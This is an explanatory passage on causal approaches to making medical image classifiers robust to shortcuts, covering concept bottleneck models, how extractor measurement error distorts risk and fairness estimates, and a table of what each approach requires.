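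It may also be unclear what a correct edit to a protected attribute would be. Removing a watermark has an obvious result, but when turning a man's chest X-ray into a woman's, researchers can't tell from the images whether body size, smoking history and past illnesses should change too.

### Extracting named variables first

The fourth approach turns the image or text into a table of variables. A doctor lists variables such as "shadow in the left lung", "enlarged heart" and "chest drain present". A network learns to detect these in the image, and a second, simpler model uses them to predict the outcome. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues called this design a concept bottleneck in 2020. In their experiments with bird photographs, these models made fewer errors than ordinary networks when the researchers changed the backgrounds.

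With named variables, the developer can draw a causal graph, leave out the chest drain, test subsets of columns across hospitals or estimate path-specific effects. A doctor can see when the network has misread an enlarged heart and correct the mistake. CausalVerse gives some idea of how much labels help. A network trained on the true variables recovered them almost perfectly, with an MCC of 0.99, but in simulated scenes with perfect labels. However, the second model can't use anything missing from the list of variables, such as a subtle texture that no doctor has named.

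The extracted variables also contain errors, and these can make a stable relation unstable. In the pneumonia example, a patient with a shadow has a 79% risk. Suppose the extractor is perfect at the first hospital, but a different scanner at the second makes it report a shadow on 20% of the X-rays that have none. There, a reported shadow means a risk of only 58%, although the patients and the disease are the same. The extractor is also a deep network, so it can learn shortcuts too, such as reporting a collapsed lung whenever an X-ray shows a chest drain.

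Measurement error can also distort a fairness analysis. Let $A$ be the patient's group and $M$ the severity of an illness, and suppose that a doctor's priority score $Y$ depends on severity alone:

$$M=2A+U,\qquad Y=M,\qquad W=M+N,$$

where $W$ is the severity that the extractor reports, and $U$ and $N$ are independent noise with variance one. A regression of the score on the reported severity and the group gives $Y\approx0.5W+A$. An analyst would conclude that the doctor favours group 1 by one point among equally ill patients, when in fact the whole difference goes through severity. Better extraction would shrink this false direct effect, and more patients would not.

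If experts read a sample of the same images, the developer can estimate how often the extractor misses a shadow or reports one that isn't there. The developer can then calculate the true share of images with a shadow, in the same way that a new hospital's disease rate was recovered from the frequency of a finding. This corrects averages but doesn't reveal which individual readings are wrong. The expert sample has to come from the hospital in question and include enough patients from each group, since error rates may differ between hospitals and between groups.

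### What each approach must be given

| Approach | What the developer must supply | What must also hold |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimization | Outcome labels, and data from several environments with correct environment labels | The environments vary every important shortcut, and the settings can be chosen without test data |
| Causal representation learning | Data from many environments or interventions, but usually no labels for the hidden variables | The changes are rich enough to separate the variables, and the model's assumptions about noise and mixing are right |
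| Counterfactual data | A suspected shortcut or protected attribute, and a way to edit it | The edits change everything that should change and nothing else |
| Named variables | A list of variables, expert labels for training the extractor, and a causal graph or several environments for choosing among them | The list covers most of what matters, and the extractor's errors are small or well understood |

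A developer with data from a single hospital can use only the last two approaches, and both require someone to name the shortcut or the relevant variables in advance. IRM can in principle discard a shortcut that nobody has noticed, as it did with colour, but only if the shortcut varies across the training environments.
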